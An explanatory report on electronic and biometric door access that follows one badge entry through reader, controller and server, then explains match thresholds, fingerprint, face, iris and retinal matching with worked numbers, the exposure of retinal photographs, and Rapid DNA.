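# Biometric and electronic door access: how it works, how AI-enabled intruders can defeat it, and who can override it

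## How an electronic door decides whom to admit

A physical access control system is the set of readers, controllers, locks and software that operates a building's doors to manage "who can go where and when", in the words of the *User Guide on Automatic Access Control Systems* (2024) from the UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA). Offices, hospitals, laboratories and government sites use these systems alongside or instead of metal keys. People identify themselves with a credential, usually a badge or a phone, or with a physical feature such as a fingerprint, face or iris. Biometrics is the automated recognition of people by such features.

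The main attraction of electronic access over a metal key is that permissions are easy to change. In *The Basics of Physical Access Control*, a primer for the US trade body the Security Industry Association, Brennan (2024) points out that an administrator can cancel a lost badge or change what it opens without going near the door, and can look up who used which door and when. But the door then depends on several computers and the links between them, and an intruder can attack any of these.

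Intruders can use artificial intelligence to imitate a face or a voice, or to break into the network that controls the doors. Building owners can also let an AI system run the doors. Both uses are easier to judge after following one ordinary entry.

### One entry from start to finish

Suppose that at 7.40 on a Tuesday Ruth arrives at the laboratory where she works and holds her badge to the reader on the wall. The reader obtains an identifier from the badge. In many older systems this is a string of 26 ones and zeros. *Guidelines for the Use of PIV Credentials in Facility Access* (Ferraiolo, Mehta and colleagues, 2018) divides the string into eight bits for the site, sixteen for the card and two for catching transmission errors. *Access and Credentials* (Reitan, 2026) compares the site code to a telephone area code. Ruth's badge has site code 99 and card number 1001.

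The reader sends this string to the controller, a unit that should sit inside the protected area and that may serve several doors. According to Jones, Williams and Anthi (2026), in *The anatomy of an access control reader*, a review from Cardiff University, the controller's decision turns on questions such as these:

1. Does the system have a record of this card number?
2. May this number open this door?
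3. May it open the door at this time?
4. Does this number need a second proof of identity, such as a PIN?

Ruth's number is on file, the laboratory is on her list of doors, and her permitted hours begin at seven. The laboratory also requires a PIN, so the controller signals the reader to ask for one, and Ruth types it in. The order can be different when the second proof is a fingerprint, because some readers check the finger themselves before they send any number to the controller.

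A site can add further rules, such as "anti-passback", under which the controller refuses a badge that has already gone in and has not come out. This stops a friend outside from using Ruth's badge after she has entered. Ferraiolo and colleagues separate authentication, which establishes an identity, from authorisation, which gives that identity permission to enter. A door should open only after both, so a genuine badge is never enough by itself.

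If every check succeeds, the controller switches a relay and the lock releases. The lock is typically an electric strike (a powered catch in the door frame) or a magnet that holds the door shut. If a check fails, NPSA advises that the reader indicate only that entry failed. A thief who saw "valid card, but incorrect PIN" would know that a stolen badge still works. A switch in the door frame detects whether the door is open, so the system can raise an alarm when someone forces the door or props it open. Ruth may not need a badge to leave, because a push bar or motion sensor, known as a request-to-exit device, can release the door from the inside.

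The controller reports the event to a server, which logs it and keeps the master database of people and permissions. Administrators use a client program to add cardholders, set which doors each one can open and at what hours, and run reports on past events. On many systems, other software can do some of this too. Jones and colleagues give the example of a personnel system that manages cardholders through the server's web interface.

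The controller decides using a local copy of the database, so it doesn't have to consult the server at each entry, but the copy can go out of date. Ferraiolo and colleagues warn that where a system stores card status locally, a revoked card still counts as valid until the next refresh. Systems also vary widely in how far their networks extend. *Physical Access Control Systems 101*, a US government guide, distinguishes standalone systems, which serve one facility and typically stay off the organisation's main network, from enterprise systems, which connect to that network and control most or all of an agency's sites.

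### What the card number establishes

The log will now show that Ruth entered the laboratory at 7.40, although the controller received only the number 1001 from site 99, followed by the correct PIN.

Jones and colleagues' central point about the controller is that it decides on the basis of a number. None of the four questions establishes that the number came from a real card or that the rightful cardholder presented it. A reader that requests only a badge's number receives the same number from the original and from a good copy. Jones and colleagues base their description of the architecture on direct experience with two large commercial products, OnGuard and C-CURE 9000, and on their judgement that most other systems are similar. This is not a survey of installed systems, but the industry and government guides describe the same division of functions.

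The number may not be unique. Eight bits allow 256 site codes and sixteen bits allow 65,536 cards per site, which is few for a worldwide industry. Jones and colleagues add that card suppliers will fill an order for any site code and card number without checking whether somebody already has them. Longer identifiers help only if the system keeps all their digits. If it shortens them, two cards can end up with the same number. Ferraiolo and colleagues note that the system will then treat both cards as belonging to one person and open the same doors for them.

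Better cards solve part of this problem. The PIV card, which US federal employees use as identification, contains a secret key. A suitably equipped reader can send the card a fresh challenge that can be answered only with that key, so a copy of the card's number won't open the door. But this check shows only that the card is genuine, so someone who took Ruth's card from her coat could still use it.

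Once the door unlocks for Ruth's badge, a second person can follow her in unless the doorway is a turnstile or something similar. NPSA concedes that an automatic system alone cannot keep out an intruder who has an authorised person's help.

### Factors, enrolment and templates

The usual remedy is to require more than one kind of proof, or "factor". The three factors are something you have (a badge or phone), something you know (a PIN) and something you are (a fingerprint, face or iris). For US federal buildings, Ferraiolo and colleagues recommend at least one factor for "controlled" areas such as the outer parts of a headquarters, two for "limited" areas and three for "exclusion" areas, which people may enter only with individual authorisation.

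The third factor, a biometric, is the only one Ruth cannot lend or forget. A match does not make it certain that the enrolled person is physically present, because biometric comparison is a matter of probability and people can build fakes. NPSA's *Biometric Authentication in Automatic Access Control Systems* makes both points, though it also calls biometrics the only way to be certain.

Before a door can recognise Ruth's finger, somebody has to enrol her, which means recording a biometric reference and linking it to her identity and permissions. She places her finger on a sensor, and software extracts the distinguishing features and stores them as a template, a numerical summary that the system compares with every later sample. The template may be stored in a central database, on her badge or on her phone. NPSA recommends recording at least two fingers for fingerprint systems and both eyes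 for iris systems.

It also calls for a trained and trusted person to watch, both to get a good sample and to prevent mischief. Preventing mischief deserves more attention, because if a stranger's finger goes on file under Ruth's name, the system will admit the stranger every morning with an excellent score, however good the sensor is. Similarly, if the system checks that the badge is valid and that the finger is on file, but not that they belong to the same person, colleagues can swap badges and still get in.

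### Scores and thresholds

Software can check a PIN for an exact match but not a fingerprint, because pressure, angle and skin condition vary, so two readings of one finger are never identical. Instead, it calculates a comparison score, which in this report is higher for a closer resemblance, and accepts the sample if the score reaches a set threshold.

The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between a person and their own template that it wrongly rejects.

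Some invented scores on a scale of 0 to 100 show how the threshold links them. Ten comparisons of people with their own templates give 46, 57, 63, 68, 72, 76, 79, 84, 88 and 91. Ten comparisons between different people give 8, 15, 19, 24, 29, 33, 38, 44, 52 and 61.

| Threshold | Same person, wrongly rejected | FNMR | Different people, wrongly accepted | FMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | none | 0% | 44, 52, 61 | 30% |
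| 50 | 46 | 10% | 52, 61 | 20% |
| 60 | 46, 57 | 20% | 61 | 10% |
| 70 | 46, 57, 63, 68 | 40% | none | 0% |

No threshold eliminates both errors, because the scores of strangers and rightful users overlap. One stranger scored 61, while one rightful user scored only 46. A better sensor or algorithm reduces the overlap. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other, so a false match rate alone is little help in judging a product.

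Real systems are far more accurate than this toy example. *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote for digital logins rather than doors, requires a false match rate of one in 10,000 or better for every demographic group and recommends a false non-match rate below 5%. The limit on false matches is stricter because a false match lets a stranger in, while a rightful user who is rejected can try again or use another method. The one-in-10,000 figure assumes impostors who make no effort to resemble anyone, so it doesn't measure how well a system resists somebody with a fake.

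NPSA puts typical false non-match rates for doors at 1% to 5%. In a building where 400 people each use the sensor twice a day, that would mean 8 to 40 wrongly rejected tries a day, so most sites have reason to allow several tries per visit. The false rejection rate is the share of legitimate users' visits that fail after all permitted tries, and the false acceptance rate is the share of impostors' visits in which any permitted try succeeds.

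Allowing three tries lets in more legitimate users, but some people, such as a bricklayer with worn fingertips, may fail all three. A 5% false non-match rate would therefore lead to only one failed visit in 8,000 if each failure were independent of the last. Extra tries also help impostors. If an impostor has a one in 10,000 chance of being accepted on each try, three tries raise it to as much as three in 10,000. NIST's rules for logins allow five consecutive failures, or ten if the system can adequately detect fakes, and then require a delay of at least 30 seconds before each further try.

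The terms "acceptance" and "rejection" can also mislead, because a false match can lead to a rejection. Biometric Update, a trade news site, gives the example of an applicant who truthfully says they have never registered but is turned away because the system wrongly matches them to someone in its database.

So far, Ruth's badge has indicated which template to use, and the door has performed verification, a one-to-one comparison with the claimed person's template. A door that relies on the finger or face alone must perform identification, a one-to-many search through everyone enrolled that produces a list of candidates ranked by likelihood. NPSA advises verification wherever possible and would keep identification for less sensitive or supervised doors, or for an extra check deep inside a secure site. One reason is that false acceptances increase with the size of the database, as a National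 Academies report notes. According to iTeh Standards' *Biometric authentication for critical infrastructure access control*, the European specification for critical sites also assumes the use of a token with the biometric.

After either kind of comparison, the controller still needs an identifier. Biometric readers that work without a badge convert the result into a number in the format the access system expects, and the decision proceeds as it did for Ruth's card.

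### Where the decision can go wrong

An intruder, or a dishonest insider, has six places to work on:

- At the sensor, an intruder can present a fake finger, face or eye.
- Beyond the sensor, an intruder can feed false data into the system, so that the sensor itself never has to capture anything.
- In the stored record, someone can steal a template, alter it, or enrol the wrong person under a valid name.
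- At the credential and the wiring, an intruder can steal or copy a badge, or record its number on the cable to the controller and send it again.
- In the management software, anyone who gains an administrator's rights can add a cardholder or widen a permission, after which the controller will correctly apply a false rule.
- Through an override, such as a key, a fire release or a guard's decision, a person can pass without the normal identity check, and NPSA warns that attackers will prefer the alternative route for people who cannot use the biometric if it is the weaker one.

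## How fingerprint, face, iris and retinal readers recognise a person

A biometric reader computes a score, then applies a threshold to it. Finger, face and eye readers compute the score in different ways, but in each case the software should extract features that differ between people and ignore what changes between scans, such as the lighting or the angle of a finger.

The choice of feature also affects how easily an intruder can get a copy. Ruth leaves fingerprints on her coffee cup and shows her face to every camera she passes, but photographing the back of her eye takes special optics.

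### Fingerprints

A fingerprint sensor records an image of the fine raised ridges on a fingertip. Software then traces each ridge to find minutiae, the places where a ridge ends or splits in two. The stored features are typically the position and orientation of each minutia, according to *A Survey of Multibiometric Systems* (2012), so a fingerprint template is essentially a list of points with directions.

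Because Ruth's finger lands in a slightly different place each time, the software shifts and rotates the new list until it fits the stored one as closely as possible, then counts the points that match. In this invented example, the finger landed four units too far right and three units too low, and the software has corrected for that. Two points match if their positions differ by no more than one unit and their directions by no more than ten degrees.

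| Stored point | New reading | New reading after the shift | Pair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 30), 40° | (16, 27), 43° | (12, 30), 43° | yes |
| (25, 18), 95° | (30, 15), 91° | (26, 18), 91° | yes |
| (33, 41), 150° | (37, 38), 155° | (33, 41), 155° | yes |
| (48, 27), 20° | (45, 9), 70° | (41, 12), 70° | no |

Three of the four points pair up. A real finger has dozens of minutiae, and the score depends on how many of them pair up. A few of a stranger's will do so by luck, so the threshold has to be well above a handful. Some of Ruth's won't if her skin is dry or cut, or if a small sensor captures a different part of her fingertip from the part she enrolled.

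Early fingerprint readers made many mistakes. Wayman's *A (condensed) Modern History of Biometric Testing in the US* lists a 1977 comparison by Fejfar and Myers in which a fingerprint device wrongly rejected 4.6% of legitimate users in the laboratory and 6.5% in the field, and wrongly accepted a little over 2% of impostors in both. Sensors and software have improved greatly since then, but the difference between laboratory and field still matters. Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory that tested biometric devices for more than fifteen years, reports in *Biometric identification devices* that a field installation performed significantly differently from what the laboratory tests had predicted. NPSA's typical range of 1% to 5% of tries wrongly rejected is therefore a safer guide for planning a door than the best figure in a brochure.

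### Faces

Modern face recognition systems use a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to choose which features to use, because a face has no convenient set of points like a fingerprint's minutiae. Software first finds the face in the camera's picture, then rotates and scales it so that the eyes fall in standard positions. The network converts the adjusted picture into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. An individual number may not correspond to anything a person would recognise, such as the width of the nose.

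The network learns to produce useful vectors through training. ArcFace, a training method for face recognition, uses labelled pictures of many people. It penalises the network unless each picture's vector is closer to the direction for the right person than to the direction for anyone else, by a set margin. After training, the developers can discard the part of the network that names the people in the training set and keep the part that produces vectors. Enrolling Ruth then means computing and storing her vector, without retraining the network.

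The usual way to compare two vectors is cosine similarity, which measures how nearly they point in the same direction:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to show the method:

| Picture | Vector | Similarity to Ruth's template |
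|---|---|---|
| Ruth's template | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 1.00 |
| Ruth this morning | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 |
| A stranger | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.36 |

All three vectors have length 1, so Ruth's score this morning is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.96. With a threshold of 0.7, the system would admit her and refuse the stranger. Some systems measure the straight-line distance between the vectors instead. For vectors of length 1, this gives the same ranking because the squared distance equals 2 − 2 × similarity.

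The method also works for other parts of the body. In *Robust retinal identity matching for patient identity verification and retrieval*, Vargas Quiros, Bontempi and colleagues (2026) used ArcFace to train a network that reduces each photograph of a retina to 512 numbers.

Faces are hard to recognise because one person's face varies with expression, angle, light and age, while different people's faces have the same basic parts in the same arrangement. The Cambridge computer scientist John Daugman used this argument in favour of the iris in *How Iris Recognition Works*, and cited tests from 2000 in which the best face algorithms had error rates of 43% to 50% on pictures taken at least a year apart. Those tests predate ArcFace and similar methods by many years, so they don't show how well a face reader bought today would perform. NIST now runs continuing tests of face algorithms that developers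 submit. Anyone applying such results to a door should check what pictures the test used, since a well-lit, front-facing portrait is much easier to recognise than a person glancing up as they walk in.

### Irises

The iris is the coloured ring around the pupil, at the front of the eye. It is about 11 mm across and full of furrows, pits and fibres, most of which form before birth. Daugman devised the method that, by his account, every iris system sold or tested up to the time of his paper used. It works as follows:

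1. A camera photographs the eye in near-infrared light, which people cannot see and which brings out detail even in dark brown irises. The iris should have a radius of at least 70 pixels in the picture.
2. Software finds the inner and outer edges of the iris, and the eyelids.
3. It gives each point on the iris two coordinates, an angle and a fraction of the distance from the pupil to the outer edge. When the pupil widens, the iris stretches like a rubber sheet, but each point keeps roughly the same coordinates.
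4. It compares small patches of the iris with wave-shaped filters of several sizes and records the phase of each result, meaning where the light and dark bands fall relative to the wave. It rounds the phase to the nearest of four quadrants, which takes two bits. Repeated across the iris, this gives 2,048 bits, the "iris code".
5. It also produces a mask of 2,048 further bits, marking the places where an eyelid, eyelash or reflection has spoiled the measurement.

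The code ignores the strength of the bands, so the camera's contrast and the brightness of the lamp have little effect.

To compare two codes, the software calculates the fractional Hamming distance, which is the number of usable bits that differ divided by the number of usable bits. A bit is usable if neither mask excludes it. This is a distance, so a lower number means a closer match, the reverse of the scores so far. In the following example each code has twelve bits, and an eyelid covers the last two:

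| Code | Usable bits | Masked bits | Bits that differ from Ruth's template | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's template | 1011001011 | 01 | | |
| Ruth this morning | 1010001011 | 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.10 |
| A stranger | 0010100010 | 01 | 5 of 10 | 0.50 |

Ruth's distance of 0.10 is realistic. Daugman found an average distance of 0.110 between pictures of the same eye, usually taken with different cameras. The stranger's 0.50 is also typical, because each bit of a stranger's code is as likely to agree with Ruth's as to disagree.

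Ten bits would be far too few for a lock. If each bit were a coin toss, about one stranger in 93 would differ from Ruth in at most one of the ten. With more bits, the share that differs between two people is less likely to be far from one half. Daugman compared 4,258 iris images, which gave 9.1 million pairs of different eyes. The distances had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.0317. For N independent coin tosses with probability p of heads, the share of heads has a standard deviation σ such that N = p(1 − p)/σ². Here N is 0.25/0.0317², or about 249. The code has 2,048 bits but behaves like only 249 tosses because neighbouring parts of an iris resemble each other. That is still enough for a lock, since a fair coin tossed 249 times will almost never come up heads in less than a third of the tosses.

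There is one complication. Ruth may tilt her head, so the software compares the codes at several rotations (seven in Daugman's test) and keeps the smallest distance. This also gives a stranger seven chances, and it lowers the average distance between different eyes to 0.458. Daugman's published odds allow for it:

| Accept at a distance up to | Odds of a false match in one comparison |
|---|---|
| 0.26 | 1 in 10 trillion |
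| 0.30 | 1 in 1.5 billion |
| 0.32 | 1 in 26 million |
| 0.33 | 1 in 4 million |
| 0.35 | 1 in 133,000 |

These odds come from the coin-tossing model, because 9.1 million comparisons are too few to measure odds of 1 in 26 million reliably. But the model fits the data closely, and later work on other populations supports it. *Recognition-Based on Eye Biometrics* (Hájek and Drahanský, 2019) reproduces the results of 200 billion comparisons among 632,500 irises in a database from the United Arab Emirates, with the same mean and a slightly larger standard deviation of 0.034. *Ethnicity and Biometric Uniqueness* (2023) made 1.36 million comparisons in a West African database and concluded that a distance below about 0.3 is extremely unlikely to come from different eyes. Daugman also compared the left and right eyes of 324 people. A person's two eyes are genetically identical, but the average distance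 between their codes was 0.497, about the same as for strangers.

The rate of the other error, wrongly rejecting Ruth, has no such simple formula because it depends on how the picture is taken. With one camera at a fixed distance and in fixed light, the average distance between two images of the same eye fell from 0.110 to 0.019. Under the less favourable conditions, the largest distance in 7,070 same-eye comparisons was 0.327, while the smallest between different eyes was 0.329. A threshold between the two would have made no errors on this data, but the gap was only 0.002.

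Daugman's odds also apply only to his kind of code. *Alpha-wolves and Alpha-mammals* (2024) notes that iris matchers based on deep learning typically don't use binary codes, although their accuracy is comparable. A buyer therefore cannot assume that an iris reader has a false match rate of 1 in 26 million.

### Searching everyone enrolled

The tiny false match rate of the iris code matters most when the door searches through everyone enrolled instead of checking one claimed identity. If P is the chance of a false match in one comparison, the chance of at least one in a search of N unrelated people is:

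1 − (1 − P)^N

Daugman gives the example of a face algorithm that makes one false match in 1,000 comparisons. A stranger compared with 200 people has an 18% chance of matching at least one of them, and the chance rises to 86% with 2,000 people.

Suppose Ruth's workplace has 400 people enrolled and a reader that just meets NIST's limit for logins, one false match in 10,000. A stranger who claims to be Ruth has a one in 10,000 chance of being accepted per try. If the door stops requiring a badge and the reader searches everyone enrolled, the chance rises to about one in 25 by the same formula. With an iris reader set to a threshold of 0.32 and odds as good as Daugman's, the chance in the same search would be about one in 65,000. The threshold can be tightened for larger databases. According to Daugman, lowering it from 0.33 to 0.27 keeps the risk of a false match in a whole search at about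 one in a million, even with a million irises on file.

In NIST's 2013 IREX IV evaluation, some algorithms could search for a single iris among 1.6 million people in less than a second, and missed the right person less than 1.5% of the time at reasonably strict thresholds. Using both eyes halved the misses, but searches took three to four times as long. The test used stored images, so it did not measure how many people fail to give a door reader a usable picture.

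### Retinas

Retinal scanning and iris recognition use different parts of the eye, though people often confuse them. The retina is the light-sensitive tissue that lines the back of the eyeball. A retinal scanner reads the pattern of the retina's blood vessels, which is visible only through the pupil with suitable optics.

A firm called EyeDentify made the retinal scanners once sold for doors. The user put an eye within a few centimetres of the device and lined up a target inside it. The device then swept a weak, non-laser infrared beam around a circle on the retina. Less light came back wherever the beam crossed a blood vessel, so the scan produced a wave with a dip for each vessel. In the later version that Hájek and Drahanský describe, the template held 96 four-bit measurements, or 48 bytes.

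The software compared two waves by their correlation, a measure of how closely they rise and fall together. It runs from +1 for a perfect match through 0 for unrelated waves to −1 for exact opposites. To allow for a tilted head, the software shifted one wave along the other and kept the best result. In practice, a correlation of about 0.7 counted as a match. EyeDentify reported that different eyes had an average correlation of 0.144, with a standard deviation of 0.117. A score of 0.7 is 4.75 standard deviations above that average, and on a normal curve a score at least that high occurs about once in a million comparisons. Like Daugman's odds, this figure is calculated from a fitted curve, but here the manufacturer supplied the data.

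### The rise and fall of the retinal scanner

In 1935 Carleton Simon and Isidore Goldstein noticed that the pattern of retinal blood vessels differs from person to person and proposed using it for identification. In 1955 Paul Tower found that these vessels were the least similar of the features he compared in identical twins. Robert Hill, the founder of EyeDentify, took up the idea of an automatic device in 1975. Others tried to adapt the cameras that eye doctors use, but these were expensive and hard to align, and their visible light was uncomfortable. Infrared light avoided the discomfort and kept the pupil from shrinking. Hill's company had a working prototype in 1981 and a commercial product about four years later.

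Customers for retinal scanners included nuclear, military and government sites. According to Wayman's history, the Naval Postgraduate School worked on retinal scanners for rooms that hold classified intelligence. Hájek and Drahanský write that the state of Illinois used the scanners to detect welfare fraud.

The best-known test of the technology is Sandia's 1991 evaluation, described by Holmes, Maxwell and Wright (1990) in *A Performance Evaluation of Biometric Identification Devices*. Nearly 100 Sandia employees enrolled on six devices, including an EyeDentify scanner, and about 80 remained fairly active. For three months they tried to be accepted as themselves. Then each entered everyone else's PIN and presented their own eye, finger, hand, voice or signature. For the retina, Hájek and Drahanský report no false acceptances and fewer than 1% false rejections. The *Handbook of Information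 Security Management* also reports no false acceptances, but gives a "crossover" error rate of 1.5%. The crossover is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common, so it describes a looser setting than the one that produced no false acceptances.

These are good results, but the evidence is limited. If all 100 volunteers had tried all the other PINs, there would have been 9,900 impostor attempts. If those attempts were independent, zero successes would still be fairly common with a true rate as high as two or three in 10,000. The volunteers also made no effort to imitate anybody's retina. Sandia trained the users, left out the first few weeks of data and re-enrolled some people who were doing badly. These steps are reasonable in a comparison of devices, but a busy entrance would have more false rejections.

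EyeDentify's last known model, the ICAM 2001, had a specified false rejection rate of 12.4% for one try and 0.4% for three. In a building where 400 people use the scanner twice a day, about 100 first tries would fail each day. If the failures were independent, three in a row would happen 0.2% of the time (0.124³). The specified 0.4% is twice that, which suggests that the failures were concentrated among certain people.

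Holmes and colleagues found that the retinal scanner worked poorly through glasses, and that some users couldn't see the target well enough without them. Strong astigmatism caused similar trouble, and bright daylight could shrink the pupil too far. Many people also disliked the device. According to the *Handbook*, some users worried that they could catch a disease from moisture on the eyecups or be harmed by the "laser", and others feared that their employer would learn about conditions such as diabetes, which can change the retina. The *Handbook* records no injury or infection, and no case of an employer using the information against an employee.

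The problem with retinal scanners was probably their price. Wayman quotes a 1984 Sandia survey that put a retinal device at $50,000 and a fingerprint device at $10,000. Hájek and Drahanský give a launch price of $2,500 for EyeDentify's first product, which is hard to reconcile with Sandia's figure, but they too say that the ICAM 2001 left the market because it cost too much. Speed was not the problem, since Wayman gives about 7 seconds per use for the retinal scanner in the 1991 test, against 6.6 for fingerprints and 5 for hand shape.

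By then iris readers were an alternative. The first commercial one had appeared in 1995, and they could work from 30 cm or more away. The biometrics market as a whole grew from $50 million in 1998 to over $1.5 billion in 2005, according to *Biometrics*, a chapter in Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*. Retinal scanners did not share in this growth, and in 2019 Hájek and Drahanský could find no retinal recognition in practical use.

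### Retinal matching in 2026

Retinal recognition has since made progress in medicine, where the aim is to catch photographs filed under the wrong patient. Vargas Quiros and colleagues trained their network on 227,004 photographs from the Rotterdam Study, a Dutch health study that has followed people for over thirty years. They tested it on other eyes from the same study and on two collections not used in training, UK Biobank and the American Age-Related Eye Disease Study (AREDS). The first task was to check whether a photograph showed the named patient, using only that patient's earlier photographs. The second was to find the right eye among thousands.

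| Collection | False match rate when FNMR is 0.5% | False match rate when FNMR is 1% | Right eye ranked first in a search | Eyes searched (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam Study | 0.04% | 0.01% | 99.7% | 4,436 |
| UK Biobank | 0.93% | 0.10% | 97.2% | 4,339 |
| AREDS | 0.11% | 0.01% | 97.6% | 8,510 |

At a false non-match rate of 1%, the network meets NIST's login limit of one false match in 10,000 on two of the three collections, but its false match rate on UK Biobank is ten times that limit. UK Biobank was the hardest case in one respect, because the network had only one earlier photograph of each eye. The test was also demanding because the wrong patient's photograph always matched in side (left or right), region of the retina and type of camera.

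The test was also easier than use at a door would be, because experts reviewed suspicious photographs before measuring accuracy and removed those that showed no recognisable anatomy, about 6% of the UK Biobank images. At a door, a person whose photograph was that poor would be left waiting outside. Picture quality had a large effect even among the remaining photographs. The network made no verification errors with the better half of the UK Biobank photographs, but with the worse half the false match rate was 3.4% at a false non-match rate of 0.5%.

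### What an intruder can collect

A false match rate doesn't measure resistance to fakes. If an intruder tries to copy Ruth's finger or eye, the risk depends on how easily the intruder can obtain the original pattern and whether the reader can detect the fake.

Of these traits, fingerprints and faces offer the least protection. Fingers leave prints on whatever they touch, and Hájek and Drahanský warn that a fake made from such a print may deceive even a sensor that checks for signs of life. Faces are visible in public, and most people have published photographs of their own.

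The iris is visible too, though a usable picture needs much more detail. Hájek and Drahanský say that a camera can capture it from several metres away, perhaps tens of metres, without the person noticing. Their chapter calls iris recognition one of the most secure technologies for access control but also advises against it for high-security areas. Both claims can hold because the iris is excellent for telling people apart but rather hard to keep secret.

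The retina has a much better reputation. *Human Recognition based on Retinal Bifurcations and Modified Correlation Function* (2021) calls it the only biometric feature that users cannot modify for fraud, because nobody can reach its blood vessels to change them. That may be true, but an intruder doesn't need to alter a retina if the scanner accepts a picture of Ruth's.

Hájek and Drahanský make a better argument. An attacker would first have to get an image of the retina, which they say is impossible without the owner's cooperation and awareness, and then imitate the optics of a living eye so that the scanner could read the fake.

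The first part has become much weaker. Ruth cooperates and knows when an optician or a clinic photographs her retina, but she has no control over the photograph afterwards. UK Biobank alone has photographed the retinas of 68,514 people, and the Rotterdam Study holds 327,519 images from 15,705 people. Vargas Quiros and colleagues describe how retinal photography is spreading from specialist clinics to primary care, national screening programmes for diabetics and portable cameras. They warn that someone with a second set of photographs linked to names could use a network like theirs to identify patients in an anonymous database. They think this is highly unlikely at present because hospitals and privacy laws keep such photographs out of reach, but they acknowledge that leaks are always a risk. They release their network only to verified users because they fear that a public version could lead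 policymakers to restrict the sharing of eye images, which would hold back research.

The second part still holds, at least for a scanner like EyeDentify's. That scanner reads a circle in infrared rather than taking a colour photograph, and matching one photograph to another doesn't show that a scanner would accept an artificial eye. However, there is little evidence that an artificial eye would fail. The *Handbook* quotes the manufacturer's statement that the system "requires a live, focusing eye", and Sandia's impostors used their own eyes. An intruder who could feed data into the system behind the sensor wouldn't need an artificial eye.

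A synthetic retinal image, however realistic, will not match Ruth unless the generator has something of hers to work from, such as a photograph or a stolen template. A real photograph is more dangerous, and it stays useful for a long time. The Rotterdam records span up to 32 years, and the network still recognised people despite changes in their eyes and in the cameras. If a clinic loses Ruth's photographs this year, they may still match her when she retires, because she cannot change the pattern they show.

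## DNA as a key to a door

DNA is extremely good at telling people apart and stays the same for life, but it makes a poor key to a door. The test takes about an hour or more, and it identifies the person whose cells are in the sample, who may not be the person at the door. In the 1997 film *Gattaca*, the hero passes the blood test at his office turnstile with another man's blood.

### From a swab to a profile

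Most human DNA is the same in everyone, so a test has to look at places that vary. Forensic laboratories mainly use markers called short tandem repeats (STRs), where a short run of DNA letters occurs several times in a row. The number of repeats differs from person to person. Ruth has two copies of each marker, one from each parent. If her mother passed on 12 repeats at one marker and her father 15, her result there is "12, 15". The US national database uses 20 core markers, so Ruth's profile in it would be 20 pairs of numbers.

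Erica Romsos, a biologist at NIST, outlines how a machine produces a profile in Forensic Magazine's *NIST Researcher Looks Toward the Future of Rapid DNA*. With some detail added, the steps are:

1. Ruth rubs a swab inside her cheek to pick up loose cells.
2. The machine breaks the cells open and extracts the DNA.
3. It makes many labelled copies of the chosen markers, because the original amount is too small to measure.
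4. It separates the copies by length. A longer copy contains more repeats, so software can convert the lengths into repeat counts.

Software or an analyst compares two profiles by checking their pairs of numbers against each other. Repeat counts are whole numbers, so two good readings of one person should match exactly, unlike two readings of a fingerprint. *FlexPlex27*, a test of the ANDE 6C machine, compared the machine's results for 204 samples with a conventional laboratory's, and all 8,160 repeat counts at the 20 core markers matched. Incomplete profiles are a more common failure than wrong counts, and the machine read all 20 markers on the first run 93% of the time.

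### The odds of a chance match

Suppose that 20% of the copies of one marker in the population have 12 repeats and 25% have 15. A random person gets 12 from the mother and 15 from the father with probability 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The reverse is equally likely, so one in ten unrelated people matches Ruth at this marker.

If people inherit the markers independently, the chance of matching at all of them is the product of the separate chances (the product rule). With 20 markers that each match one person in ten, that chance is 0.1²⁰, or one in 100 billion billion, in a world of about eight billion people.

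Relatives are much more likely to match. At any one marker, Ruth's brother has a one in four chance of inheriting the same two copies as Ruth, a one in two chance of sharing one, and a one in four chance of sharing neither. If he shares one, the other still has to match by chance, which happens 22.5% of the time on average. His chance of matching at the marker is therefore 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.225 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.3875.

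| Person compared with Ruth | Chance of a match at one marker | Chance of a match at all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated person | 0.1 | 1 in 100 billion billion |
| Parent or child | 0.225 | 1 in 9 trillion |
| Full brother or sister | 0.3875 | 1 in 170 million |
| Identical twin | 1 | certain |

These frequencies are invented. Real calculations use measured ones for each marker and allow for shared ancestry within a population. But the pattern is general, and even the brother's chance of matching here is lower than the 1 in 26 million that Daugman gives for the iris at a threshold of 0.32. At such odds, a false match is far more likely to come from a mislabelled swab than from chance.

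DNA can distinguish most people, but identical twins are difficult to tell apart. In *Crime investigation through DNA methylation analysis*, Rana (2018) still described distinguishing them as a big challenge for forensic science. An iris reader would do better, since even genetically identical eyes have different irises.

### Rapid DNA machines

A Rapid DNA machine is about the size of an office printer and performs every step after the swab. The FBI's *Guide to All Things Rapid DNA* (2026) reports that processing a mouth swab takes one to two hours, without a laboratory or any human interpretation, and that about 85–90% of swabs yield a full profile. When a swab fails, the operator has to take another or send a sample to a laboratory. A machine handles one to five samples per run, depending on the model.

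These figures suit a police station but not an entrance. If the 400 people at Ruth's workplace all gave a swab on Monday morning, a machine that ran five samples every 90 minutes would finish on Saturday, and 40 to 60 people would have to try again.

The FBI has approved two Rapid DNA machines, the ANDE 6C and the RapidHIT ID, for police stations that take DNA from people under arrest. Accredited laboratories also use Rapid DNA, and it can help identify bodies after a disaster. Since 1 July 2025, FBI standards have allowed its use on crime-scene samples for searches of CODIS, the US system of DNA databases, but on 1 May 2026 no cartridge was yet approved for this. HSToday's *FBI Approves Thermo Fisher Scientific’s Rapid DNA Crime Scene Profiles* reports the first approval, for a RapidHIT ID cartridge. A qualified analyst must still review each crime-scene profile before a search.

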